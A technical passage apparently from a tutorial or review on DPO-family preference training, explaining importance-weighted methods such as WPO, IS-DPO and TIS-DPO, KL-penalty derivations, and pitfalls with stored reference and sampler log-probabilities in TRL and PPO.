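The WPO weight has one factor for each response, and Zhou and Agrawal tested removing each factor separately. Removing the rejected response's factor did more harm than removing the chosen response's. This suggests that it is more important for the rejected response than for the chosen one to resemble what the policy currently writes. The evidence is indirect, because the ablation changed only the weights and added no fresh responses.

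A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that training against a bad answer can improve only the responses where the policy would have given it. If the policy gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the training can improve at most one response in 10,000, but if it gives it a third of the time, the training can improve up to a third. Good answers, by contrast, leave the most room for improvement when the policy rarely writes them.

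Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since their gain from adding on-policy data seems to have come from replacing only the rejected responses. This is compatible with their finding that the chosen response's quality matters more. A developer with a limited sampling budget could keep excellent old responses as chosen and sample new rejected ones, provided that a judge confirms the old response is better and the label can't be inferred from a response's source.

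Without that judge, training on fresh samples can increase errors, as it did in the speech study. In the first stage of bridge training, with Qwen3-TTS as the expert, CosyVoice's error rate fell from 3.9% to 3.2% with DPO and 3.3% with WPO, close to the expert's 3.1%. The second stage, which used fresh rejected responses, raised the error rate by 1.04 points with DPO (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50) and 1.01 points with WPO (0.68 to 1.39).

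Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting the improved model's speech may have discouraged what it had just learned. They can't confirm this, because the second stage also changed the chosen responses and reset the optimiser. But the labels were questionable by then, because the procedure always counted the expert's speech as better even though the model had become almost as intelligible. WPO doesn't correct for this kind of error. Its weight depends on how probable the responses are, so it gives a fresh response more influence whether or not it deserved to be rejected.

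## Correcting old pairs with importance ratios: IS-DPO

WPO multiplies a pair's loss by the probability of its responses under the policy but doesn't divide by their probability under the sampler. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces IS-DPO, which does both, weighting each old pair by its full importance ratio. The method is meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps moving away from the reference model while its responses stop improving or get worse. The paper attributes part of this problem to the KL penalty implicit in the DPO loss, which works as intended only on fresh pairs.

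### The penalty inside the DPO loss

Write $\ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the change in a response's log-probability since training began, and $\rho=\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)$ for the difference between the two changes in a pair. The margin is then $m=\beta\rho$. Training starts at a margin of zero, and a Taylor expansion around that point gives

$$-\log\sigma(m)\approx\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

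For the worked pair, $\ell$ is 3 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, so $\rho=5$ and $m=0.5$. The expansion gives 0.693 − 0.250 + 0.031 = 0.474, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places.

The linear term favours a wider margin. The squared term penalises a wide margin in either direction, whichever response the judge preferred, and so restrains the policy. This holds only for small margins. At $m=4$ the expansion gives 0.693, the same as at $m=0$, but the true loss is 0.018 and still falling.

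Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out how this restraint relates to the KL penalty of RLHF. Since the label doesn't matter, take two independent responses from a sampler $\mu$, and let $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Multiplying out the gradient of $\tfrac12\rho^2$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12\rho^2\right]=2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\ell\,g]-2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\ell]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$$

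If the current policy wrote the pairs, $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one, so the second term vanishes. The first term is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. (Tang and colleagues give the constant as 1 because they halve the gradient one time too many. Nguyen and colleagues initially leave it unspecified.) With the constant of 2, the penalty has strength $\beta$ relative to the linear term, as in the RLHF objective. Near its starting point, DPO on fresh pairs therefore applies the intended KL penalty without computing it explicitly.

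### What replaces it on old pairs

Now let the reference model write the pairs. The average of $\ell$ is then $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, and the gradient becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\ell\,g]+2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]$$

Nguyen and colleagues focus on the second term. A training step moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected stored responses, and the effect grows as the policy moves further. The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset, which no judge has assessed.

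That account is a little too simple, because the first term raises the probability of stored responses that have already lost some. The two terms sum to $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\ell-\bar\ell)\,g]$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average of $\ell$. The penalty therefore pulls the log-ratios towards their own average, not towards zero as a proper restraint would. If every stored response lost half its probability, every $\rho$ would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

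Tang and colleagues observe that the average of $\tfrac12\rho^2$ equals the variance of $\ell$, which makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the reference model writes response C once in 10,000 attempts and A and B equally often the rest of the time. The policy has drifted until it writes C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 3.9. The variance of $\ell$ is 21 over the policy's own responses but only 0.008 over the reference model's, because C hardly ever appears among them. On old pairs, the penalty is therefore very small even though half the policy's output has changed.

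Tang and colleagues also tested for the mismatch experimentally. In a toy problem, the policy was a copy of the reference distribution shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. The penalty on offline samples had several minima, some far from a shift of zero, so reducing the penalty step by step need not reduce the KL divergence. They then trained language models on summarisation and tracked the penalty and the KL divergence. The two rose and fell together when $\beta$ was large, but the relationship became much looser as the policy moved away from the reference when $\beta$ was small. Even when the two were closely related, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the penalty ranged from 0.03 to 3, so a small absolute error in the penalty could correspond to a large change in the KL divergence.

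Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) had already blamed the same mismatch in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. They argued that DPO loses its KL penalty because the stored pairs do not cover the same responses as the reference model, and they replaced the penalty with an ordinary likelihood term on the data used to train the reference model. Their importance sampling concerns the choice between the two responses in a stored pair. It does not change the selection of stored pairs, so it does not correct for their age.

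### The corrected loss

IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of its current to its original probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IS}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w\log\sigma(m_\theta)\right],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the weight that Ackermann and colleagues gave to old pairs when refitting a reward model, applied here to the policy's own loss.

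The proof takes one line. Let $F(y_1,y_2)$ be the expected DPO loss on two responses once a judge has labelled them. The judge sees only the text, so $F$ does not depend on the sampler. Averaging over pairs from the reference model gives

$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,F(y_1,y_2)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\,F(y_1,y_2)$$

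The reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving the average loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, which is the objective of online DPO. The same argument with $\nabla_\theta\tfrac12\rho^2$ in place of $F$ shows that the weighted penalty again has the gradient of the KL divergence, multiplied by 2. The last step of the printed proof drops the 2, which changes the strength of the penalty but not its direction. As with WPO, the trainer has to treat the weight as a constant, so the theorem keeps it outside the gradient.

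If the reference model sampled the worked pair, its ratio is $e^{3}\times e^{-2}=e$, or about 2.72. Multiplying by this ratio raises the loss from 0.474 to 1.29 and the gradient weight from 0.378 to 1.03. The pair now has a larger gradient weight than it did at the start of training, because the policy has become more likely to generate it.

### Shared support and a known sampler

The cancellation works only if the denominator is positive for every response the policy can write. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the policy and the reference model have the same support, meaning they can produce the same responses. This assumption holds in theory because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. It fails if the sampler used top-p truncation, which sets the probability of the less likely tokens to zero.

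The other condition is harder to meet. The denominator must be the probability under the model that wrote the response, but IS-DPO always uses the probability under the reference model. This is correct when the starting checkpoint generated the whole dataset. It can't be correct for two of the three datasets in the experiments. The policy was a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, released in 2024, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data dates from 2022 and UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models. The paper does not name the model that wrote the pairs in the third dataset, a set of Reddit summaries.

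With another sampler $\mu$, the reference model's probabilities no longer cancel. The weighted average then runs over responses with probabilities proportional to

$$\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start of training the ratio is 1 for every pair, even if the policy would never have written any of them. The weights then reflect only how the policy changes during training, so in Guo and colleagues' terms they correct for the gradual shift but not the initial one. The error can be large. If another model had written the worked pair with log-probabilities of −40 and −45, the correct ratio would be $e^{-2}\times e^{-5}$, or 0.0009, and using the reference model's probabilities instead would make the weight about 3,000 times too large.

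*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by computing every importance ratio from the probabilities that the sampler logged when it generated the response. A developer can do the same for DPO if those probabilities are still available.

### Four actions

To show the effect of the correction, Nguyen and colleagues use a problem with four possible actions, which play the part of responses. The rewards and the reference model's probabilities determine the optimal policy for each $\beta$:

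| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.97 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

They compared the gradient of the penalty with that of the KL divergence using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was high for large $\beta$, but fell quickly as $\beta$ decreased and could become negative. With the importance ratio, it stayed high throughout.

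If each action has its own adjustable score, the cosine at the optimal policy is 0.60 for $\beta=0.5$ and −0.04 for $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the first action's probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.03. A KL penalty would raise it again, but the penalty on old pairs lowers it further, because the action's log-ratio of −2.7, though a large fall, is still above the average of −4.2 over the reference model's samples. The same step slightly increases the probability of the second action, which the policy already produces more often than the reference model does. A step that reduces the penalty therefore increases the KL divergence.

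The reference model covers all four actions, so under otherwise ideal conditions DPO still reaches the optimal policy, with or without the ratio. The linear and higher-order terms make up for the misdirected penalty. The correction matters when the data is limited, when training stops early, or when the policy cannot represent the optimum. All three conditions usually apply to language models.

The example also shows what the correction costs. For weights that average 1, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of samples, is one divided by the average squared weight. Here that gives

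$$\left(\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right)^{-1}$$

for single responses, and the square of this for pairs, because the two draws are independent. At $\beta=0.5$ it is 65% for responses and 43% for pairs. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 11% and 1%. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would then carry as much information as about 114 pairs from the optimal policy itself.

The last figure includes pairs that match the second action with itself. These pairs make up 1% of the dataset but 94% of the total weight, and they contribute nothing to training because their margin is always zero. Among pairs of different actions, the effective sample size falls from 46% to 16%, which is still a substantial loss for a problem with only four actions.

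### Capping the ratio

The problem is much worse for real responses, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. *VESPO* (2026) states, in a derivation for reinforcement learning, that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. To roughly estimate the effect, suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a pair with $T$ tokens in total, the effective sample size is then a fraction $e^{-0.01T}$ of the actual sample size. This fraction is 33% for the worked pair, which has 110 tokens, but less than 1 in 20,000 for a pair of 500-token responses.

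Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, as the reinforcement learning method GSPO does, removes most of this variance. But the proof needs the full product, so it no longer applies, just as WPO with length normalisation no longer matches its thought experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the product and truncate it, so that no pair can count for more than a constant $\epsilon$. Their formula, however, reads $w=\max(\text{ratio},\epsilon)$, which sets a floor. A cap requires the minimum:

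$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

The abstract of the conference version, in which Nguyen and colleagues describe clipping the ratio "to a maximum value", confirms that they meant a cap. The difference is serious for anyone who implements the formula as printed. With $\epsilon=e$, three pairs would get these weights:

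| Pair | Exact ratio | With a minimum | With a maximum, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked pair | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Log-probabilities down by 3 in total | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.72 |
| Log-probabilities up by 10 in total | 22,026 | 2.72 | 22,026 |

The printed version leaves the dangerous weights alone and raises the ones that should be small.

Capping the ratio reduces variance but adds bias. After truncation, each pair counts in proportion to the smaller of its probability under the policy and $\epsilon$ times its probability under the reference model. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for single tokens when the ratio has a floor and a cap. The remaining bias is at most proportional to the amount by which the two models' probabilities differ beyond those limits.

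In the example with the rare response C, pairs containing C should make up 80% of all pairs with two different responses, but they make up 0.04% of those in the dataset. The exact ratio restores the 80% by giving each pair containing C 10,000 times the weight of a pair of A with B. A cap of $e$ prevents such large weights but leaves pairs containing C with 0.4% of the total weight. Truncation therefore loses most of the correction where the policy has drifted furthest. Ackermann and colleagues had the same problem and dealt with it by making their weights almost equal.

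### Results for summaries and chat

The experiments compare IS-DPO with DPO and three methods designed to limit over-optimisation. RPO adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, χPO adds a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, and length-regularised DPO discourages long answers.

For Reddit summaries, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, instead of people, labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The policies trained for two epochs with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, using three random seeds. At 0.01, every method except IS-DPO and χPO showed clear over-optimisation. The earlier methods tended to peak after 30% to 40% of the training data and then decline, whereas IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at each $\beta$. At 0.01 it stayed much closer to the reference model than the others, but at 0.1 it moved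 further away.

The chat experiments used $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch of training. The first two columns give win rates in percent against the chosen responses in Anthropic's data, with standard deviations over three seeds. The other two columns come from models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 (0.5) | 71.1 (0.6) | 5.81 | 5.39 |
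| RPO | 81.5 (0.4) | 66.5 (0.4) | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 83.9 (0.8) | 58.0 (1.0) | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 (1.5) | 67.2 (1.4) | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 (0.6) | 74.0 (0.9) | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beats DPO by about 3 points on Anthropic's data with both judges. However, the GPT judge (GPT-4 in the main text, GPT-4o mini in the appendix) was used on only 256 prompts, so each of its win rates has a standard error of about 2.7 points from the choice of prompts. On AlpacaEval, χPO came first, and IS-DPO's lead over DPO is about four of the 805 prompts.

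These are also the datasets that other models wrote, so the gains can't come from the exact correction the theorem describes. The paper doesn't run online DPO, which would show how much of the gap the ratio closes, or compare IS-DPO with WPO.

### A correction or a brake

Nguyen and colleagues offer a second explanation for their results, and it fits the evidence better. When the policy moves its probability to responses that the dataset lacks, the stored pairs become improbable and their weights shrink. The updates then fade until training in effect stops by itself. In the summary runs with weak regularisation, the policy settled at a square-root KL divergence of about 5.5, without anyone choosing a stopping point on held-out data. They call the bias from missing responses a blessing in disguise, because the policy no longer learns from pairs that are unlike its own responses.

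The average ratio supports this reading. It must equal 1 over responses sampled from the reference model, however far the policy has moved, because $\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=1$. In the experiments, the average fell during training. Either the dataset contained too few of the responses that had become more probable under the policy, or its responses did not come from the reference model. In both cases, the weighted pairs no longer represented the policy.

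The distance at which training stopped supports the same conclusion. The square root of the KL divergence was 5.5 at that point, so the divergence was about 30. On average, a response from that policy has therefore gained about 30 in log-probability, and a pair about 60. Weighting such pairs correctly would take weights around $e^{60}$, but the best cap in the tests, with a win rate of about 92%, was $e^{1}$.

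Slowing training with these weights is useful, and the weights, like WPO's, take almost no compute. But they can't replace fresh samples, because the policy learns almost nothing more once the weights have shrunk.

### Token weights that measure something else

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name, but its importance weights target an ideal dataset rather than the current policy. DPO treats all the tokens of a response alike, even though a good response can contain poor tokens and a bad response good ones. The weights make the real dataset stand in for one in which all tokens in chosen responses have the same expected reward, and all tokens in rejected responses likewise share one.

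The weights come from two auxiliary models, one biased towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. A token's reward is estimated as the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. If the good model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the bad model gives it 0.1, the token gets a weight of 3 in a chosen response and one third in a rejected one. Each weight multiplies its token's log-ratio inside the margin, whereas the IS-DPO ratio multiplies the whole pair's loss.

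Liu, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of making the auxiliary models. They prompted one model to be harmless or harmful, fine-tuned one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones, or ran DPO once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The table gives the percentage of Llama 2 7B's responses that the classifier Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Method | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Trained on Anthropic's data |
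|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| TIS-DPO, prompted models | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7 | 92.6 |

The trained models show large gains, which come from the weights themselves. On PKU-SafeRLHF, giving every token the same weight reduced the result to 74.9%, and random weights reduced it to 21%.

The token weights in TIS-DPO do not correct for the age of a pair, because the trainer fixes them before training. A pair has the same weights at the first update and at the thousandth, however much the policy has changed. For this reason, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of density ratios across the sciences, separates these token weights from ratios for whole responses and from length-normalised ratios.

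The source of the responses still affected how well the token weights worked. Liu, Bai and colleagues suspect that the prompted models did poorly because other models had written the dataset, which made the prompted models' probabilities a worse guide to the quality of its text. When Llama 2 generated the pairs itself, the prompted version produced safe responses 68.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for DPO on the same pairs.

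## Which stored log-probabilities stay valid after a refresh

TIS-DPO can store its token weights because they do not depend on the policy in training. Stored log-probabilities need more care. Suppose a developer finishes a round of DPO, samples new pairs from the resulting checkpoint, has a judge label them, adds them to the old pairs and starts a second round. The files may now hold log-probabilities of the old responses under the policy, the reference model and the sampler, and a change to the system affects each of them differently:

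| Stored log-probability under | New policy weights | New reference model | New tokenizer or chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| the policy | recompute | no effect | recompute |
| the reference model | no effect | recompute | recompute |
| the sampler | keep | keep | keep, with the original tokens |

In the worked pair, the starting checkpoint was both the sampler and the reference model. It gave the chosen response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected response −48. At the end of the first round, the policy gives them −42 and −50. With the starting checkpoint still as the reference model, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

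### Two settings in TRL

Hugging Face's TRL library, which contains the DPO trainer, has two relevant settings, both off by default. `precompute_ref_log_probs` stores the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole training set before the first update. `sync_ref_model` replaces the reference model during training. By default, it does this every 512 updates, and the new reference model's weights are 60% the policy's and 40% the previous reference model's.

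TRL's DPO trainer does not allow precomputed reference log-probabilities when the reference model is updated during training, according to Hugging Face's documentation for the development version, written when 1.10.0 was the latest stable release. This rules out the simplest way to use an outdated reference value within a single run. Precomputation is also unavailable for streaming datasets. Developers who write their own training loop, or carry stored values from one run to the next, are not protected by this restriction. An experimental add-on described in Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* also updates the reference model during DPO. Its documentation contains no warning about precomputed values, so it is safer to leave precomputation off there too.

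Restarting the trainer can change the reference model without the developer noticing. In the second round, TRL uses the first-round checkpoint as the reference model by default, not the original reference model. To keep the original, the developer has to load it and pass it to the trainer.

Reference values also need checking when training uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. According to an earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer can get these values by switching the adapter off. If the second round continues training the first round's adapter, switching it off gives the base model instead of the first-round checkpoint. The same page suggests merging the first adapter into the base model and training a new one, or loading the first adapter twice and freezing one copy as the reference.

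### A stored value in place of the policy's

The sample loss code in Hugging Face's *Training customization* runs both the policy and the reference model on every batch, with gradient tracking turned off only for the reference model. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens and compares the two models.

Now suppose a developer saves time by reading the policy's log-probabilities, −42 and −50, from a file. The loss of 0.474 is correct, but it no longer depends on the policy's weights, so its gradient is zero and the pair does not train the policy.

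If every pair in the batch used stored policy log-probabilities, the loss would have no gradient and the software would normally stop with an error. A refreshed dataset can hide this mistake. When the old pairs use stored values and the new ones do not, the batch still has a gradient and the average loss looks normal, but only the new pairs train the model. Storing only the chosen response's value, perhaps because several pairs share that response, is worse, because training then lowers the rejected response's probability without directly raising the chosen one's.

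This mistake is easier to make with WPO and IS-DPO, because both treat the policy's probability in a pair's weight as a constant when computing gradients. Its value must still be current, so a correct program recomputes the policy's log-probability at each update. The program then uses the log-probability with its gradient in the margin and a copy without the gradient in the weight.

### A cache from the previous reference model

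Suppose the reference model moves and now gives −43 and −49. TRL's default synchronisation would have about this effect. If log-probabilities mixed in the same proportions as weights, which is only roughly true, the new values would be −43.2 and −49.2. Using the rounded values, the margin is

$$0.1\times\left[(-42+43)-(-50+49)\right]=0.2$$

and the loss is 0.598. A program that still reads −45 and −48 from its cache gets 0.5 and 0.474. The gradient still has the right direction, but its weight is 0.378 instead of 0.450, about 16% too small.

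The outdated cache also changes the optimal policy. If the judge prefers the chosen response 62% of the time, the optimal margin is 0.5. The policy already has that margin when it is computed from the old cache, but with the new reference model the margin still has to grow by 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$, that means multiplying the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^3$, or about 20.

A run that uses the old cache for every pair is still a coherent DPO run, but it measures every pair against the old reference model, which isn't what the developer intended. Mixing reference models is more serious. If the old pairs keep their cached values and the new pairs get values from the new reference model, the loss combines two objectives with different optimal policies, and the $\pi^*$ formula holds for neither reference model.

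A change that shifts the reference log-probabilities of both responses equally cancels out in DPO, but not in methods that train on single responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, fit each response's log-ratio to a target based on its reward, so nothing cancels an error in the reference log-probability. They compute the reference log-probabilities before training. They also sample responses from the reference model, score them, and convert each training response's reward into its rank among those scores. Replacing the reference model would therefore require new samples and scores as well as new log-probabilities.

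Fireworks AI, a company that hosts model training, recommends versioning the cache of reference log-probabilities by tokenizer and base model revision. Those two labels are not enough for a refresh, because the original and first-round checkpoints can share both, so the cache also needs an identifier for the exact reference weights, such as a hash of the files.

### When every importance ratio is 1

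The third mistake affects methods that reweight old pairs by their importance ratio, which is 2.72 for the worked pair. If the program uses the sampler's stored log-probabilities in place of the policy's, the numerator equals the denominator, so the ratio is 1 for every old pair and IS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO. If the stored values also replace the policy's in the margin, the worked pair has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient throughout training.

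Recomputing too much has the same effect. A developer who distrusts old values might run the current policy over the whole dataset and overwrite the sampler's stored log-probabilities. The ratio's numerator and denominator are then equal again, and the sampler's original values can't be recovered unless someone kept its checkpoint.

IS-DPO as published can also cause this error, because it uses the reference model's probability in the denominator. If the second round starts with the reference model equal to the policy, the old pair from the worked example gets a ratio of 1, although its true ratio is still 2.72. Storing the sampler's log-probabilities in a separate column avoids this.

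The faulty weights average exactly 1 and have an effective sample size of 100%. For pairs from the first round, these values are suspicious, even though they look reassuring.

### What the sampler's log contains

A developer can record the sampler's log-probabilities while generating new samples. But inference software may report a value other than the log of the probability used to sample the token.

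Temperature is one reason a stored log-probability can be wrong for the importance ratio, because inference software may report the value from before or after temperature is applied. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises each to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales them to about 0.88 and 0.12. For a 60-token response that took the more likely of two such tokens every time, the summed log-probabilities before and after temperature differ by 5.6, and using the wrong sum changes the ratio by a factor of about 280. The ratio needs the value after temperature because the response was sampled from that distribution. To measure how far the weights have moved, the developer should instead evaluate both models at temperature 1.

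Top-p truncation also changes the log-probabilities. With a top-p of 0.9 and two leading tokens at 0.60 and 0.30, the sampler drops all other tokens and rescales these two to 0.67 and 0.33. This rescaling can add up to 0.105 to each token's log-probability, or up to 6.3 over 60 tokens. Anyone reweighting samples like those in SimpleMix would need to account for both settings.

A response's log-probability also depends on the text before it, including the markers a chat template adds to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and any instructions in a system prompt. Hugging Face's trainer automatically applies the model's template to data stored as a conversation but leaves plain text unchanged. If the sampler answered through a chat interface and the developer saved only the bare prompt and response, the trainer evaluates the response in a different context. The sum of token log-probabilities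 also changes depending on whether it includes the marker that ends the response.

Saving the text is not always enough to recover the tokens, because the same string can correspond to several token sequences and retokenizing it may not produce the one that was sampled. A leading space can also change the tokens. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt "The sky is" has no space after it, so the chosen text begins with one, and most tokenizers would encode that answer differently without it. Token-by-token ratios across models with different tokenizers are meaningless because the tokens do not correspond.

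Truncation by the trainer can cause a larger error than any of these. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, so a 600-token prompt leaves room for only 424 tokens of a 500-token response. At an average log-probability of −0.7 per token, the trainer's sum is about −297, whereas the sampler's logged sum is −350. An importance ratio computed from these sums would be about $10^{23}$, even if the two models were identical.

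The last difference is numerical. Inference software and training software may use different precision and add numbers in a different order, so the same weights give slightly different log-probabilities. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token typically add up to about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens, which changes the ratio by a factor of 1.4. A consistent error of 0.01 per token adds up to 10, which changes the ratio by a factor of 22,000. DPO is much less sensitive, because $\beta=0.1$ reduces an error of 0.3 in a log-probability to 0.03 in the margin.

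### Which reference model to use next

After a refresh, the developer can keep the original reference model, replace it with the checkpoint that wrote the new pairs, or first fine-tune on chosen responses. The choice determines what happens to the worked pair and to the cache:

| Reference model for the second round | Initial loss on the worked pair | Cached reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 0.474 | valid for old pairs |
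| Checkpoint that wrote the new pairs | 0.693 | all invalid |
| 60:40 mixture of the two | about 0.598 | all invalid |
| Model fine-tuned on chosen responses, also used as the starting policy | 0.693 | all invalid |

Keeping the original reference model takes the least compute, because only the new pairs need reference log-probabilities. Both rounds also have the same optimal policy as their target, with its distance measured from the same model. Kim and colleagues did this in their on-policy rounds.

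In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO should keep the policy close to the model that produced the training samples. Each time they collect new pairs, they therefore use the current policy as both the sampler and the reference model. They trained Gemma 2B on about 10,000 prompts per task and held the total number of labelled pairs constant. The table gives win rates in percent against the datasets' reference texts, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

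| Training | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Offline DPO | 72.0 (2.4) | 82.2 (4.4) | 77.5 (0.9) |
| New pairs at every update, fixed reference | 77.2 (0.4) | 90.6 (0.9) | 96.9 (0.6) |
| New pairs at every update, moving reference | 89.5 (1.4) | 93.5 (0.4) | 97.7 (1.4) |
| Two collections, moving reference | 80.2 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.4) | not reported |

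The last row is the closest to a single refresh. For summaries, the policy trained for 300 updates on pairs from the starting checkpoint, generated a second set, then became the new reference model and trained for another 300 updates. It scored 8 points higher than offline DPO without additional labels. Xu and colleagues did not report a run with two collections and a fixed reference model, so the gain could come from the newer pairs, the newer reference model or both. Its 3-point lead over fully on-policy DPO on summaries is small given a standard deviation of 2.3 over three runs, though they call it significant.

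The runs with new pairs at every update isolate the effect of moving the reference model, which added 12 points on summaries. The explanation given for this gain is doubtful, because the KL penalty has no effect on the gradient when the reference model is replaced before every update. Each run trained five adapters and merged them, however, so small differences between the adapters may have left some penalty. Moving the reference may have helped by removing the limit on how far the model could drift from the starting checkpoint.

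The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so a policy that used that extra freedom to exploit the reward model's errors would have scored well. All methods used $\beta=0.1$, and a fixed reference with a smaller $\beta$ would have been a useful comparison. Xu and colleagues also tested a much better fixed reference model, which they trained with their own method until it stopped improving. On-policy DPO still did worse with this reference than with the moving one, so the quality of the reference model does not explain the gain.

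Moving the reference model also made training unstable. With one adapter, performance deteriorated early. Using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference did not prevent this, but training five adapters together did. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that training was unstable when the reference model was fixed, so neither choice is stable in general.

In *BPO*, the trainer removes each pair from the dataset after using it, so every pair in use comes from the current reference model. A developer who keeps old pairs after a refresh can't match this with a single reference model, because different models generated the old and new pairs. Using the model that generated each pair as its reference would bring back the mixture of objectives that an outdated cache causes.

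Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses when a dataset's sampler is unavailable. This changes the policy after it has generated the new pairs, so they are slightly off-policy before DPO begins. Suppose fine-tuning raises the worked pair's log-probabilities to −38 and −49. The new policy is about 60,000 times as likely to generate the chosen response as the rejected one, but the loss returns to 0.693 because the fine-tuned model is also the new reference, and DPO still trains the policy to widen the gap.

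This preparation can also lower quality. Matrenok and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions to LeetCode programming problems lowered its average pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. They tested fine-tuning as an alternative to preference training, not as a first step, so the result is only a reason for caution. For one refresh that keeps the old pairs, the original reference model is the simplest default. Replacing it makes more sense when the developer wants the second round to move further from the starting checkpoint and has an independent judge to check the results.

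### "Old" log-probabilities in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO also store log-probabilities, usually under the name "old". These values are computed with the weights that sampled the response, and they must stay unchanged until the trainer has finished with that response.

Suppose the sampler generated a token with probability 0.50 and the policy now gives it 0.65, so the ratio is 1.3. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO stops rewarding a further increase, even if the token helped produce a good answer. If the program replaced the old value with 0.65, the ratio would return to 1 and the policy could raise the probability again. Repeating this at every update would disable the limit completely. Training would still continue, because the numerator depends on the policy's weights and so the loss would still have a gradient.

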